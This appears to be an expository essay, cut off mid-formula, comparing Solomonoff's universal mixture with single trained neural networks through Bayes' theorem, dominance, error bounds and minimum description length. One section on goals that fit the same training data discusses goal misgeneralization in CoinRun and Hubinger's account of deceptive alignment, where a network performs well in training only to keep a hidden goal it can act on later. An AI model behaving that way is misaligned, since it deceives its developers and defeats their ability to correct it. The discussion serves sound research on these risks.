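# Solomonoff's mixture of programs and the single trained network

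## Background on learning from data with many hypotheses or with one

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by averaging over all of them. The average covers infinitely many programs and no computer can calculate it exactly, so researchers use the method as a standard of comparison and build approximations to it.

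Today's AI systems are neural networks, which also learn from data to predict. But training a network ends with one setting of its internal numbers, and the network uses only that setting for every later prediction. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on why neural networks work so well, proposes that training is a workable way to search for simple algorithms that explain the data. If that is right, some of what mathematicians know about Solomonoff's programs might also hold for networks. Whether it does depends in part on the difference between keeping many hypotheses and keeping one, which Bayesian statistics can describe.

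### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

A hypothesis is anything that assigns probabilities to data, such as a computer program or a neural network with its internal numbers fixed. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give two simple examples. The hypothesis that a coin is fair assigns heads a probability of one half, whatever the earlier tosses were. The hypothesis that a deck of cards lies in a certain order assigns probability one to a single card at each turn, and which card that is depends on the cards already dealt.

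A forecaster has three hypotheses, A, B and C, about the weather in a town. Before looking at any data, the forecaster gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior. A gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each. The probability of rain on Monday is 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B and C. On Monday it rains. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the observed data, so A has a likelihood of 0.4, and B and C each have 0.6.

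Bayes' theorem combines the two numbers. Multiply each prior by the matching likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood of h) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of Monday's rain | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
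| C | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The posterior is the weight a hypothesis has after the data are observed. Hypothesis A predicted Monday's data less well than its rivals did, so its weight fell relative to theirs, but it still has the largest posterior because its prior was larger.

The total of the fourth column, 0.50, is the probability of rain on Monday averaged over all three hypotheses, with each weighted by its prior. Rathmanner and Hutter write this average as ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), where ν runs over the hypotheses, w(ν) is the prior of each, and ν(x) is the probability it gives to the data x. The predictor that uses this average is called the mixture. After Monday, it uses the posteriors as weights instead of the priors.

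Bayes' theorem gives no method for choosing the priors. In the example, the forecaster made them up. Solomonoff proposed a general way to set them for every hypothesis that a computer can express.

### Universal machines and the weight of a program

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine, with an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Different tables make machines for different tasks. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate all the others. Its input is a coded description of the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input. An ordinary computer is also a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. On a universal machine, a program is a string of 0s and 1s, and its length is the number of bits in the string.

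Suppose someone feeds such a machine coin flips, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the first L flips spell out a particular L-bit program is (1/2)^L, or 2^-L. Solomonoff's method gives the program this same weight.

Counting gives the same number. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, all treated as equally likely. If a program is three bits long, the machine does the same thing whatever bits follow the third, so all 128 strings that begin with the program behave like it, which is one string in eight, or 2^-3. A four-bit program has 64 such strings, or one in sixteen. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that this argument assumes no preference for simplicity at the outset. Short programs get more weight because more strings begin with them. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program twenty bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

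Short programs correspond fairly well to what people mean by simple explanations. A few words of code can print a thousand 9s in a row, but a program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain the digits. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The priors in the weather example would fit programs of one, two and two bits. Real programs are far longer, but their relative priors depend only on the differences in their lengths.

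In the simplest version of the method, each program prints one fixed sequence, but the mixture can still give probabilities between zero and one. If a cat is behind one of two doors and a dog is behind the other, a person who is 60% confident that the cat is on the left and the dog on the right gives a probability of 0.6 to finding the cat behind the left door, though neither arrangement involves any randomness. The probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture likewise come from uncertainty about which program is correct. One can also build the mixture from programs that output probabilities, and Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

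Program length depends on the choice of universal machine. For any string, however complicated, somebody could design a machine on which a very short program prints it. The usual reply is that reasonable machines can imitate one another using a short translating program, so switching between them changes complexities by no more than the translator's length. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the random coin flips and adds up the weight of every code that leads to the same hypothesis. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight from a short code or from a great many longer ones.

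### How training arrives at one network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, including its weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. Even the cartoon example in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and ten other adjustable numbers, and the networks behind current AI systems have billions or more. Every choice of these numbers gives a different function, and so a different hypothesis.

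The loss measures a network's error by comparing its outputs with the desired ones. For fixed training data, the loss depends only on the weights, so training is a search for weights that make it small. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates the direction in which the loss rises most steeply and moves the weights a small step the opposite way.

One can follow gradient descent by hand with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.6, where the slope is −4.8. The next step moves w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Real networks have vastly more weights, and many settings of those weights fit equally well. For example, with two weights u and v and the loss (u + v − 3)², any pair that adds up to 3 gives zero loss.

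According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the weights start as small random numbers, and most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a sample of the data. Training stops when the loss is low enough, often on examples that the developers have held back for checking. By then, training has passed through a long series of hypotheses, each a set of weights, and kept only the last.

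When a network outputs probabilities, for instance for the next word of a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the likelihood. But plain gradient descent does not specify a prior or compute a posterior over the alternative hypotheses, and it takes experiments to find out what sort of hypothesis it tends to reach.

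Large systems go through several rounds of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual ones: predicting large bodies of data, imitating worked examples, and then reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to a reward more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from answers that a computer can check. Each round starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

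### Three things to do with a posterior

On Monday evening, the forecaster in the example has posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for hypotheses A, B and C, and wants to predict whether it will rain on Tuesday. Suppose that after a wet Monday, the probability of rain on Tuesday is 0.8 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.1 under C.

The forecaster can average the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. This mixture gives rain a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.41, so Tuesday is more likely to be dry than wet. Another option is to use only the top hypothesis, the one with the largest product of prior and likelihood. That is A, which gives rain a probability of 0.8. The forecaster can also pick one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the posteriors. This posterior draw gives 0.8 four times in ten, and 0.2 or 0.1 the rest of the time.

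Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* uses the same posteriors for three hypotheses that classify a new case as positive or negative. The most probable hypothesis, with 0.4, classifies the case as positive, but the other two, with 0.6 between them, classify it as negative, so negative is the more probable answer. Mitchell uses statisticians' names for the three procedures. The average is the Bayes optimal classifier, the top hypothesis is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, and prediction from a random draw is the Gibbs algorithm.

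Mitchell also shows that the top hypothesis can be described in terms of code length. The negative base-2 logarithm of a hypothesis's prior can be read as the length, in bits, of a code for the hypothesis, and the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood as the length of a code for the data given the hypothesis. These lengths are 1 bit and about 1.3 bits for A, and 2 bits and about 0.7 bits for each of B and C, so A has the shortest total. Choosing the hypothesis with the shortest total is the two-part form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, and with these codes it always gives the same hypothesis as MAP.

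The mixture gives Tuesday's rain a probability of 0.41, which matches none of the three hypotheses, because a mixture's prediction need not be the same as any of its members'. The mixture also changes with new data. If Tuesday is dry, the posteriors become roughly 0.14 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.46 for C, so the mixture gives most of its weight to the two hypotheses that predicted dry weather. A forecaster who settled on A on Monday evening and used it for every later forecast would be relying on a point hypothesis, meaning a single hypothesis that makes all the predictions. A trained network with frozen weights is also a point hypothesis.

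The choice among the three procedures matters when several hypotheses keep substantial weight and disagree about a case that has not yet come up. It would have mattered little if A had ended Monday with a posterior of 0.99, and B and C with 0.005 each. The mixture would then have put the probability of rain at 0.79, close to A's own 0.8, and a random draw would nearly always have picked A. Mathematicians can prove a limit on the total error of Solomonoff's mixture, and that limit applies to the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

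### Goals that fit the same training data

People who worry about the behaviour of advanced AI systems are concerned about hypotheses that fit the same training data but disagree about which goal to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so a player trying to reach either the coin or the end would have done well on all of them. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained networks still got through the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

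Moving the coin is a case of distribution shift, a difference between a network's inputs in training and its inputs in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same ways of acting are best for both throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the shift that causes trouble, in which hardly any training situations distinguish the true goal from its stand-in but most situations in use do.

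A goal-program is a hypothesis that produces its outputs by pursuing some goal. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are two possible goal-programs for CoinRun. If they produce the same play on the training levels, they have the same likelihood, so by Bayes' theorem the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. More levels of the same kind would not change this ratio. If the priors are Solomonoff's and the program for going right is ten bits shorter than the program for reaching the coin, then the program for going right is 1,024 times as probable as the other, both before and after training.

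In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares networks that behave identically in training for different reasons. One pursues what its developers want. Another has a different goal and performs well only so that training won't change that goal before it can act on it. Hubinger asks which of them gradient descent would find. For the case where chance differences between training runs matter little, he answers partly by simplicity, measured by how much code it would take to write down each network's algorithm, and partly by how much computation the algorithm needs.

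The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also compares forecasting an AI's motivations to Bayesian inference. Several quite different motivations could earn the highest reward in training, so a forecast must consider what else makes some of them more likely than others, such as simplicity. The essay recommends sampling forecasts from the posterior rather than choosing the motivation that training favours most. The single most probable goal-program is the top hypothesis, and expecting a trained network to contain it requires a further claim about where gradient descent ends up.

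## Why averaging over all programs gives an error bound

The limit on the total error of Solomonoff's mixture depends on one short inequality. This inequality holds for a mixture of three hypotheses as well as for a mixture of every program, so we begin with the simpler case of three.

### How the weights move

A forecaster gives a prior of 1/2 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 80% of the time, and 1/4 to the hypothesis that it always lands heads. The first five tosses are heads and the sixth is tails.

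| Tosses so far | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "80% heads" | Weight of "always heads" | Mixture's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| One head | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Five heads | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Five heads, one tail | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.70 |

The last column shows the mixture's output at each stage. The output is always a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, even when "always heads" holds 72% of the weight. The tail then rules out "always heads", and "80% heads", which had kept a modest weight in the average, now has the most weight.

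The mixture's formula is the same as in the weather example,

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x),

where the priors w(ν) are all positive and add up to at most one. To predict the next symbol a, divide ξ(xa), the probability of the sequence with a added, by ξ(x). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the same calculation as pooling the advice of many predictors.

Solomonoff's mixture uses this formula with a far larger pool, which contains every source of data whose probabilities a program can compute. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) writes the prior of a hypothesis ν as w(ν) = 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities.

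### Dominance

Every term in the sum Σ w(ν)·ν(x) is zero or more. If one deletes all the terms except one, the total can only shrink or stay the same. So for every sequence x and every hypothesis ν in the pool,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x).

This property is called dominance. In the coin example, the mixture assigned the six tosses a probability of about 0.024. The "80% heads" hypothesis assigned them 0.8^5 × 0.2, or about 0.066. Multiplying that by the hypothesis's prior of 1/4 gives about 0.016, which is less than 0.024, as dominance requires.

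Dominance limits how far the mixture can fall behind any member of its pool. To see this, score each prediction by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a predictor's total log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the entire sequence. The mixture's extra loss, compared with a hypothesis ν, is therefore

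ln ν(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w(ν)).

Over the six tosses, the mixture's total log loss is 3.72 and the "80% heads" program's is 2.73. The difference is about 1, within the limit of ln 4, or 1.39.

The limit on the difference in loss holds for any sequence, even if an opponent who knows the mixture chooses each symbol to make it predict badly. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that an individual program can still do better than the mixture on a particular sequence. A program that prints only zeros has no loss on a string of zeros, while the mixture always has some. But under Solomonoff's prior, the program's total advantage is at most its length in bits times ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693, or less than 0.001 per symbol over a million symbols.

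### Solomonoff's theorem

Suppose first that the true source is a program that prints one fixed sequence. It gives each correct symbol a probability of one, so it has no log loss, and the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the program's weight in the mixture.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses dominance to bound the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. When a guess is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, this probability can never fall below the true program's prior. If that prior is 2^-1000, the probability can halve at most 1,000 times, so the forecaster makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even on an endless sequence.

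With a random source, even someone who knows the true probabilities will guess wrong from time to time. The theorem for this case measures how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones. Call the true source μ, and assume that it is in the pool and has a positive prior, an assumption known as realizability. At each step, take the difference between μ's probability and the mixture's for every possible next symbol, square these differences and add them up. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give the result that Solomonoff published in 1978:

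expected total of the squared differences, over all steps ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

The proof first bounds the sum of the squared differences at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ to ξ, which is easier to add up across steps. This divergence is the average of ln(μ's probability ÷ ξ's probability) for the next symbol, when μ produces the symbols. If the true probabilities of rain and no rain are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture's are 0.6 and 0.4, the squared differences add up to 0.080 and the divergence is about 0.092.

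Adding the divergences over all the steps combines the logarithms as before, so the expected total is the average of ln(μ(x) ÷ ξ(x)) for the whole sequence. By dominance, ξ(x) is at least w(μ)·μ(x), so the ratio is never more than 1/w(μ) and the expected total is never more than ln(1/w(μ)). This limit holds however long the sequence gets.

With Solomonoff's prior, ln(1/w(μ)) equals K(μ) times ln 2, so the limit on the total squared error is about 693 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the source produces only 0s and 1s and the mixture's probability of a 1 is off by 0.1, its probability of a 0 is also off by 0.1, and the step adds 0.02 to the total. Errors of at least that size can therefore occur at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, however long the sequence is.

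An unlucky run could exceed the average, but rarely by much. Hutter reports a sharper result for the Hellinger distance, a similar measure that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its total exceeds ln(1/w(μ)) by 20 or more is less than one in 20,000. Poland and Hutter prove an exponentially larger limit for using the top hypothesis alone.

The proof does not assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as many results in statistics do. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the whole sequence, so its prediction for the next symbol may depend on all the earlier symbols, as it would for text or the weather.

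No cleverer method could do much better across all sources. Hutter notes that for most sources, errors in proportion to the source's complexity are unavoidable. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, and without knowing in advance which one is coming, nobody can guess the bits of most of them much better than by chance.

### When the errors come and what they cost

The theorem limits the total error, but the errors can occur at any time. For example, a program that prints a million 1s and then 0s forever is only slightly longer than one that prints 1s forever, because "a million" takes few bits to write. If the longer program is the true source, the mixture will predict another 1 with near certainty just before the first 0 arrives.

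Hutter shows that after n 1s in a row, the mixture's probability of a 0 is roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. Because a short program can print 2^20, the mixture gives a 0 more probability after 2^20 observations than after an ordinary number of about the same size. Leike describes the convergence as both fast and slow, because the total number of errors is small but the mixture's remaining uncertainty shrinks more slowly than any function that a program can compute.

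For someone who already has data, a limit on future errors is more useful than a limit on total errors. Hutter gives one that depends on how much of the source's description is missing from the data so far. In his example, the same picture repeats, and describing it takes about a million bits, so the total limit allows about a million errors. After the first picture, the limit on future errors is a small constant, since all that remains to learn is that the picture repeats.

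These results also require the forecaster to see each outcome and update the weights before the next prediction. Hutter points out that the bound on total error doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the next prediction after a fixed number of observations. If someone stops updating the mixture at that point and keeps using it to predict, the same mistake can recur indefinitely.

The mixture's predictions can converge without its weight concentrating on the true program. If two programs give the same probability to every observation, as the two CoinRun goal-programs do in training, the mixture can predict perfectly while its weight stays divided between them. Hutter accepts this because the mixture is meant to predict the next symbol well, even if no one can tell which program is producing it.

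The squared differences also count every step equally, though some mistakes do far more harm than others. Hutter has a separate theorem for decisions, in which each step carries a loss between 0 and 1. One forecaster picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture, and a second does so using the true probabilities. The square root of the first forecaster's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the second's by at most √(2 ln(1/w(μ))), which is about 37 for a source of 1,000 bits. If the second forecaster's total expected loss is 1 million, the first's is at most about 1.08 million.

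This bound is good when losses are small and frequent. But one unit is the largest loss possible in a single step, and even if the informed forecaster would lose nothing, the theorem allows the other to lose up to 1,386 units. If a loss of one unit represents a dam collapse, a limit of 1,386 collapses is too high to be reassuring.

### Sources outside the pool

Solomonoff's theorem depends on realizability, which for the universal mixture means that some program can compute the true source's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, since every physical system they know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate.

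The mixture can learn to predict some sources outside its pool. If a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate, no hypothesis in the pool describes the coin exactly. Leike shows that the mixture still learns to predict the coin, because the pool contains hypotheses that put the probability of heads arbitrarily close to the true value. The limit on extra log loss doesn't require realizability, so even on a source that no program can describe, the mixture does nearly as well as the best predictor in its pool.

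The assumption that the pool contains the true source is much stronger when the pool is smaller. Poland and Hutter warn that the true source must in general be in the pool, though a hypothesis close enough to it can also give good predictions. When hypotheses differ by continuous numbers, as settings of a network's weights do, no exact setting has a positive prior probability, and the error bound takes a different form.

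### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run the universal mixture or any other method that gives the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) sets out the argument in a few steps.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. A program can generate this sequence one symbol at a time by running the predictor on the symbols so far. If the predictor gives a probability below one half that the next symbol is a 1, the program writes a 1, and otherwise it writes a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half.

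The sequence can look simple. Neth gives the example of a predictor that always assigns probability one half to the next bit being 0. The rule then produces 0 every time, and the predictor still gives even odds on the next bit, however many zeros have come before.

A program for the contrary sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few more instructions. If that code is 1,000 bits long, the universal mixture would make little more than 1,000 wrong guesses on a sequence that the predictor never learns. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether elegant computable methods could at least be universal over large sets of simple sequences. Putnam's construction implies that a computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex.

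The universal mixture is exempt from the argument only because it is incomputable. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. The mathematician Leonid Levin therefore included them in the mixture. A computer can then approach ξ(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that produce x.

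But a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, ξ(xa) and ξ(x), and a ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise. Sterkenburg gives a second diagonal argument, which proves that the predictions can't be approached from below. A computer can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but no one can ever tell how close the latest estimate is. A forecaster with a deadline has to stop at some point, and if a program decides when, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats.

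### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg disputes the claim, often made by admirers of Solomonoff induction, that it justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The mixture is reliable because of dominance, and the proof of Solomonoff's theorem needs the true source to have a positive prior, whether or not the source is simple. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) also states that the convergence proof requires only dominance, and shows that some distributions have this property without being Solomonoff priors.

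Sterkenburg adds that the link between a program's weight and its length depends on how one describes the mixture. The usual description uses fair coin flips as the random input. But many other random inputs, including biased coins, give the same family of mixtures, and then length alone no longer determines a program's weight.

The mixture's predictions converge, but the limit on their total error depends directly on the source's prior. A source with a prior of 2^-1000 has a limit of 693, and one with a prior of 2^-1,000,000 has a limit of about 693,000. Since the priors of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than one, all but a few of them must be tiny, and any choice of priors favours some sources over others. Hutter shows that no other prior that a short program can compute improves on Solomonoff's limit by more than a constant. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, so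 the mixture quickly learns sources that short programs can generate, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether most sources in the world are of that kind.

Sterkenburg's other objections concern approximation. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that practical methods could try to approach, but every computable approximation fails on some sequence, so none has the universal reliability that made the standard attractive. Neth shows that two approximations can fail on different sequences, and that seeing the same further evidence may make their predictions diverge. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even when an approximation's average gap from the mixture is tiny, its errors can grow exponentially with the source's complexity.

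Nearly anything can count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The usual approach is to fix a universal machine and limit the length and running time of its programs. But for any computable method, however poor, one can design a universal machine on which that method is the only program within those limits. Calling a neural network an approximation of Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the machine and the limits and shows how close the match is.

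One could answer that nobody would use such a contrived machine, and that a claim about a natural one might well be informative. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for preferring one machine. But they would be arguments for favouring certain hypotheses over others, as every practical learning method must, and they would not rely on the universal guarantee.

### Mixtures that a computer can run

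Sterkenburg's criticism applies to the claim of universality. Dominance doesn't require a universal pool, and the limit on extra log loss, which he proves for any countable pool of predictors, also holds for small mixtures. If a mixture gives each of a million hypotheses that a computer can run a prior of one in a million, its total log loss on any sequence, however long, exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

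Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that this mixture predicts badly, but all million hypotheses predict it badly too. The mixture's loss on that sequence is at least ln 2 per symbol, and each hypothesis's total loss is at most 13.8 lower than the mixture's. So over a thousand symbols, the mixture loses at least 693 and every hypothesis loses at least about 679.

A mixture can be computable even if it includes infinitely many programs. Leike discusses a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that are longer or take longer to run. Its error guarantee covers sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If such a source always prints the same sequence, the number of wrong guesses in the first n symbols grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. This bound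 is weaker than Solomonoff's, which stays fixed as n grows, but a computer could in principle run this predictor.

Running a mixture of a million hypotheses takes about a million times as much computation as running one, because the computer must calculate every hypothesis's prediction and update its weight at every step. The error bound also depends on which hypotheses are in the mixture, so if they all predict badly, the mixture can satisfy the bound and still be useless.

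## What is lost when one hypothesis replaces the average

A forecaster without enough compute to run a million hypotheses can run just the best one. A developer who trains a network and then freezes it saves even more compute by no longer checking whether another hypothesis has become better. Using one hypothesis and freezing it have different drawbacks, so we start with a forecaster who uses one hypothesis at a time but chooses again after every observation.

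### Predicting from the top hypothesis

Poland and Hutter distinguish two main ways to predict with one hypothesis instead of the average. In one of them, static MDL, the forecaster finds the top hypothesis for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. After seeing that symbol, the forecaster searches again and may choose a different hypothesis.

Let ρ(x) be the largest value of w(ν)·ν(x) over all hypotheses ν. Dynamic MDL's prediction for the next symbol a is ρ(xa) ÷ ρ(x), which is the mixture's formula with a maximum in place of the sum. This requires finding the top hypothesis separately for every possible next symbol, which, according to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, takes about as much computation as the full mixture.

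Static MDL is the common method in practice. Poland and Hutter note that fitting a neural network with regularisation amounts to static MDL, or an approximation of it. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, for instance for large weights. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the penalty is read as the negative logarithm of a prior, then the top hypothesis has the lowest sum. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, a shorter 2004 version of the work, adds that training without a penalty searches for the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, whatever its prior. Real training usually finds only a local optimum, and whether its result resembles a top hypothesis or a posterior draw is an empirical question.

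Suppose a forecaster using static MDL predicts the tosses of a fair coin, with a prior of 1/2 on "fair" and 1/2 on "always tails". If the first toss is tails, "always tails" scores 1/2 and "fair" scores 1/4, so static MDL adopts "always tails" and gives heads a probability of zero. If heads comes next, the log loss is infinite. The mixture would have given heads a probability of 1/6, for a log loss of about 1.8. Because of cases like this, static MDL has no finite limit on its expected log loss, so Poland and Hutter use squared differences, which can't exceed 2 at any step.

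Under the same assumption as Solomonoff's theorem, that the true source μ is in the pool, they prove these limits on the expected total of the squared differences:

| Predictor | Limit, where w is the true source's prior | Limit if w = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, normalised | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,031 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,504 |

All three limits are finite, so even the top hypothesis's predictions converge to the true probabilities. But for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the mixture's limit is 693, while static MDL's is a number with more than 300 digits. Poland and Hutter consider a limit that large irrelevant in practice.

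The limits on losses from decisions differ in the same way. If the true source has a prior of 1/1,024 and a forecaster with knowledge of that source would lose nothing, the mixture's expected total loss is at most about 14, while the limit proved for static MDL is 43,008.

### Where the proof for the mixture breaks

The top hypothesis satisfies the same dominance inequality as the mixture's probability when it is used to score data that have already arrived. Its score ρ(x) is the largest of the products w(ν)·ν(x), so it is at least w(μ)·μ(x).

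The proof fails when the forecaster turns these scores into predictions. The mixture's probabilities for the possible next symbols never add up to more than one, and multiplying its successive predictions gives ξ(x), its probability for the whole sequence. Dynamic MDL may use one hypothesis to score a 0 and another to score a 1, so ρ(x0) and ρ(x1) can add up to more than ρ(x). When they do, the forecaster has to divide the two predictions by their sum, and each division adds the logarithm of that sum to the log loss.

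Poland and Hutter limit this extra cost as follows. The logarithm of a number is at most the number minus one, so the extra cost at a step is at most

(Σ ρ(xa) − ρ(x)) ÷ ρ(x),

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols a. To find the expected cost, multiply by μ(x), the true probability of reaching x. The ratio μ(x) ÷ ρ(x) now stands outside any logarithm, and dominance limits it only to 1/w(μ). Adding up the remaining differences over all strings and steps makes most terms cancel and leaves at most one. The total extra cost is therefore at most 1/w(μ), where the mixture has no such cost at all.

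Static MDL has a related problem. Its predictions sum to one at each step, but the hypothesis behind them may change between steps. When it does, the product of the predictions is not the probability that any single hypothesis gives to the data, so dominance no longer bounds it. Poland and Hutter get their bound by showing that static and dynamic predictions can't stay far apart for long.

### The switching example

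Poland and Hutter use an example in which every observation is a 1 to show that a tighter proof could not avoid the exponentially larger limit.

In one example, a pool contains 1,024 hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/1,024. The true hypothesis predicts 1s forever. Each of the other 1,023 switches to predicting 0s forever at a different step, from step 1 to step 1,023, and predicts 1s before that. Each of the first 1,023 observations rules out exactly one hypothesis, and the remaining hypotheses have all predicted every observation so far correctly.

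Before step t, 1,025 − t hypotheses survive, and one of them predicts a 0. The mixture therefore gives a 0 a probability of 1/(1,025 − t), which is 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/25 at step 1,000 and 1/2 at step 1,023. After that, only the true hypothesis is left. Multiplying the mixture's probabilities for the 1s gives

1,023/1,024 × 1,022/1,023 × … × 1/2 = 1/1,024,

so its total log loss is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. This is exactly as much as dominance allows. The squared differences add up to only about 1.3.

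With dynamic MDL, the best score for another 1 is 1/1,024. The best score for a 0 is the same, because at every step some surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. After normalising, the prediction is even odds at each of the 1,023 steps. Each step adds 1/2 to the sum of the squared differences, which comes to 511.5. The maximum doesn't depend on how many hypotheses survive, so after 1,000 observations the prediction for the next one is no better than it was at the start.

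The number of errors static MDL makes depends on how the forecaster breaks ties, since all the surviving hypotheses have the same score. A forecaster who happens to prefer the true hypothesis makes no errors, while one who always prefers the hypothesis about to switch makes 1,023.

| Predictor | Total squared difference | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, normalised | 511.5 | 709 |
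| Static MDL, ties go to the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Static MDL, ties go to the next to switch | 2,046 | infinite |

Ties are not essential to the bad case. Slightly larger priors for the hypotheses that switch early would produce the same 1,023 errors.

Equal priors are arguably unfair to the top hypothesis. With Solomonoff's prior, "1s forever" would normally have a shorter program than "1s until step 613", so static MDL would choose it from the start. The top hypothesis does well when the truth is simple, but it runs into trouble when many wrong hypotheses rank above the truth.

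*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) counts prediction errors when each hypothesis predicts one fixed sequence. The hypotheses are numbered from simplest to most complex, and the true one is number m. Static MDL uses the simplest hypothesis that fits the data so far, so it can make up to m − 1 errors, one for each simpler hypothesis. A weighted majority vote makes about 2 log₂ m errors if hypothesis number i has a prior proportional to 1/i². If the true hypothesis is number one million, static MDL can make up to 999,999 errors, while the vote makes about 40. The vote makes fewer because each error rules out hypotheses holding at least half the remaining weight, whereas an error by static MDL may rule out only the hypothesis it was using.

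### Drawing a hypothesis at random

A posterior draw also uses a single hypothesis, but it avoids the exponential penalty. In the switching example, suppose the forecaster draws a hypothesis from the posterior, keeps it until an observation refutes it, and then draws again from the survivors. Before step t, the hypothesis in use is equally likely to be any of the 1,025 − t survivors. Only one of them predicts a 0, so the chance of an error is 1/(1,025 − t), which is also the probability that the mixture gives to a 0. Over all the steps, the expected number of errors is

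1/1,024 + 1/1,023 + … + 1/2 = H_N − 1,

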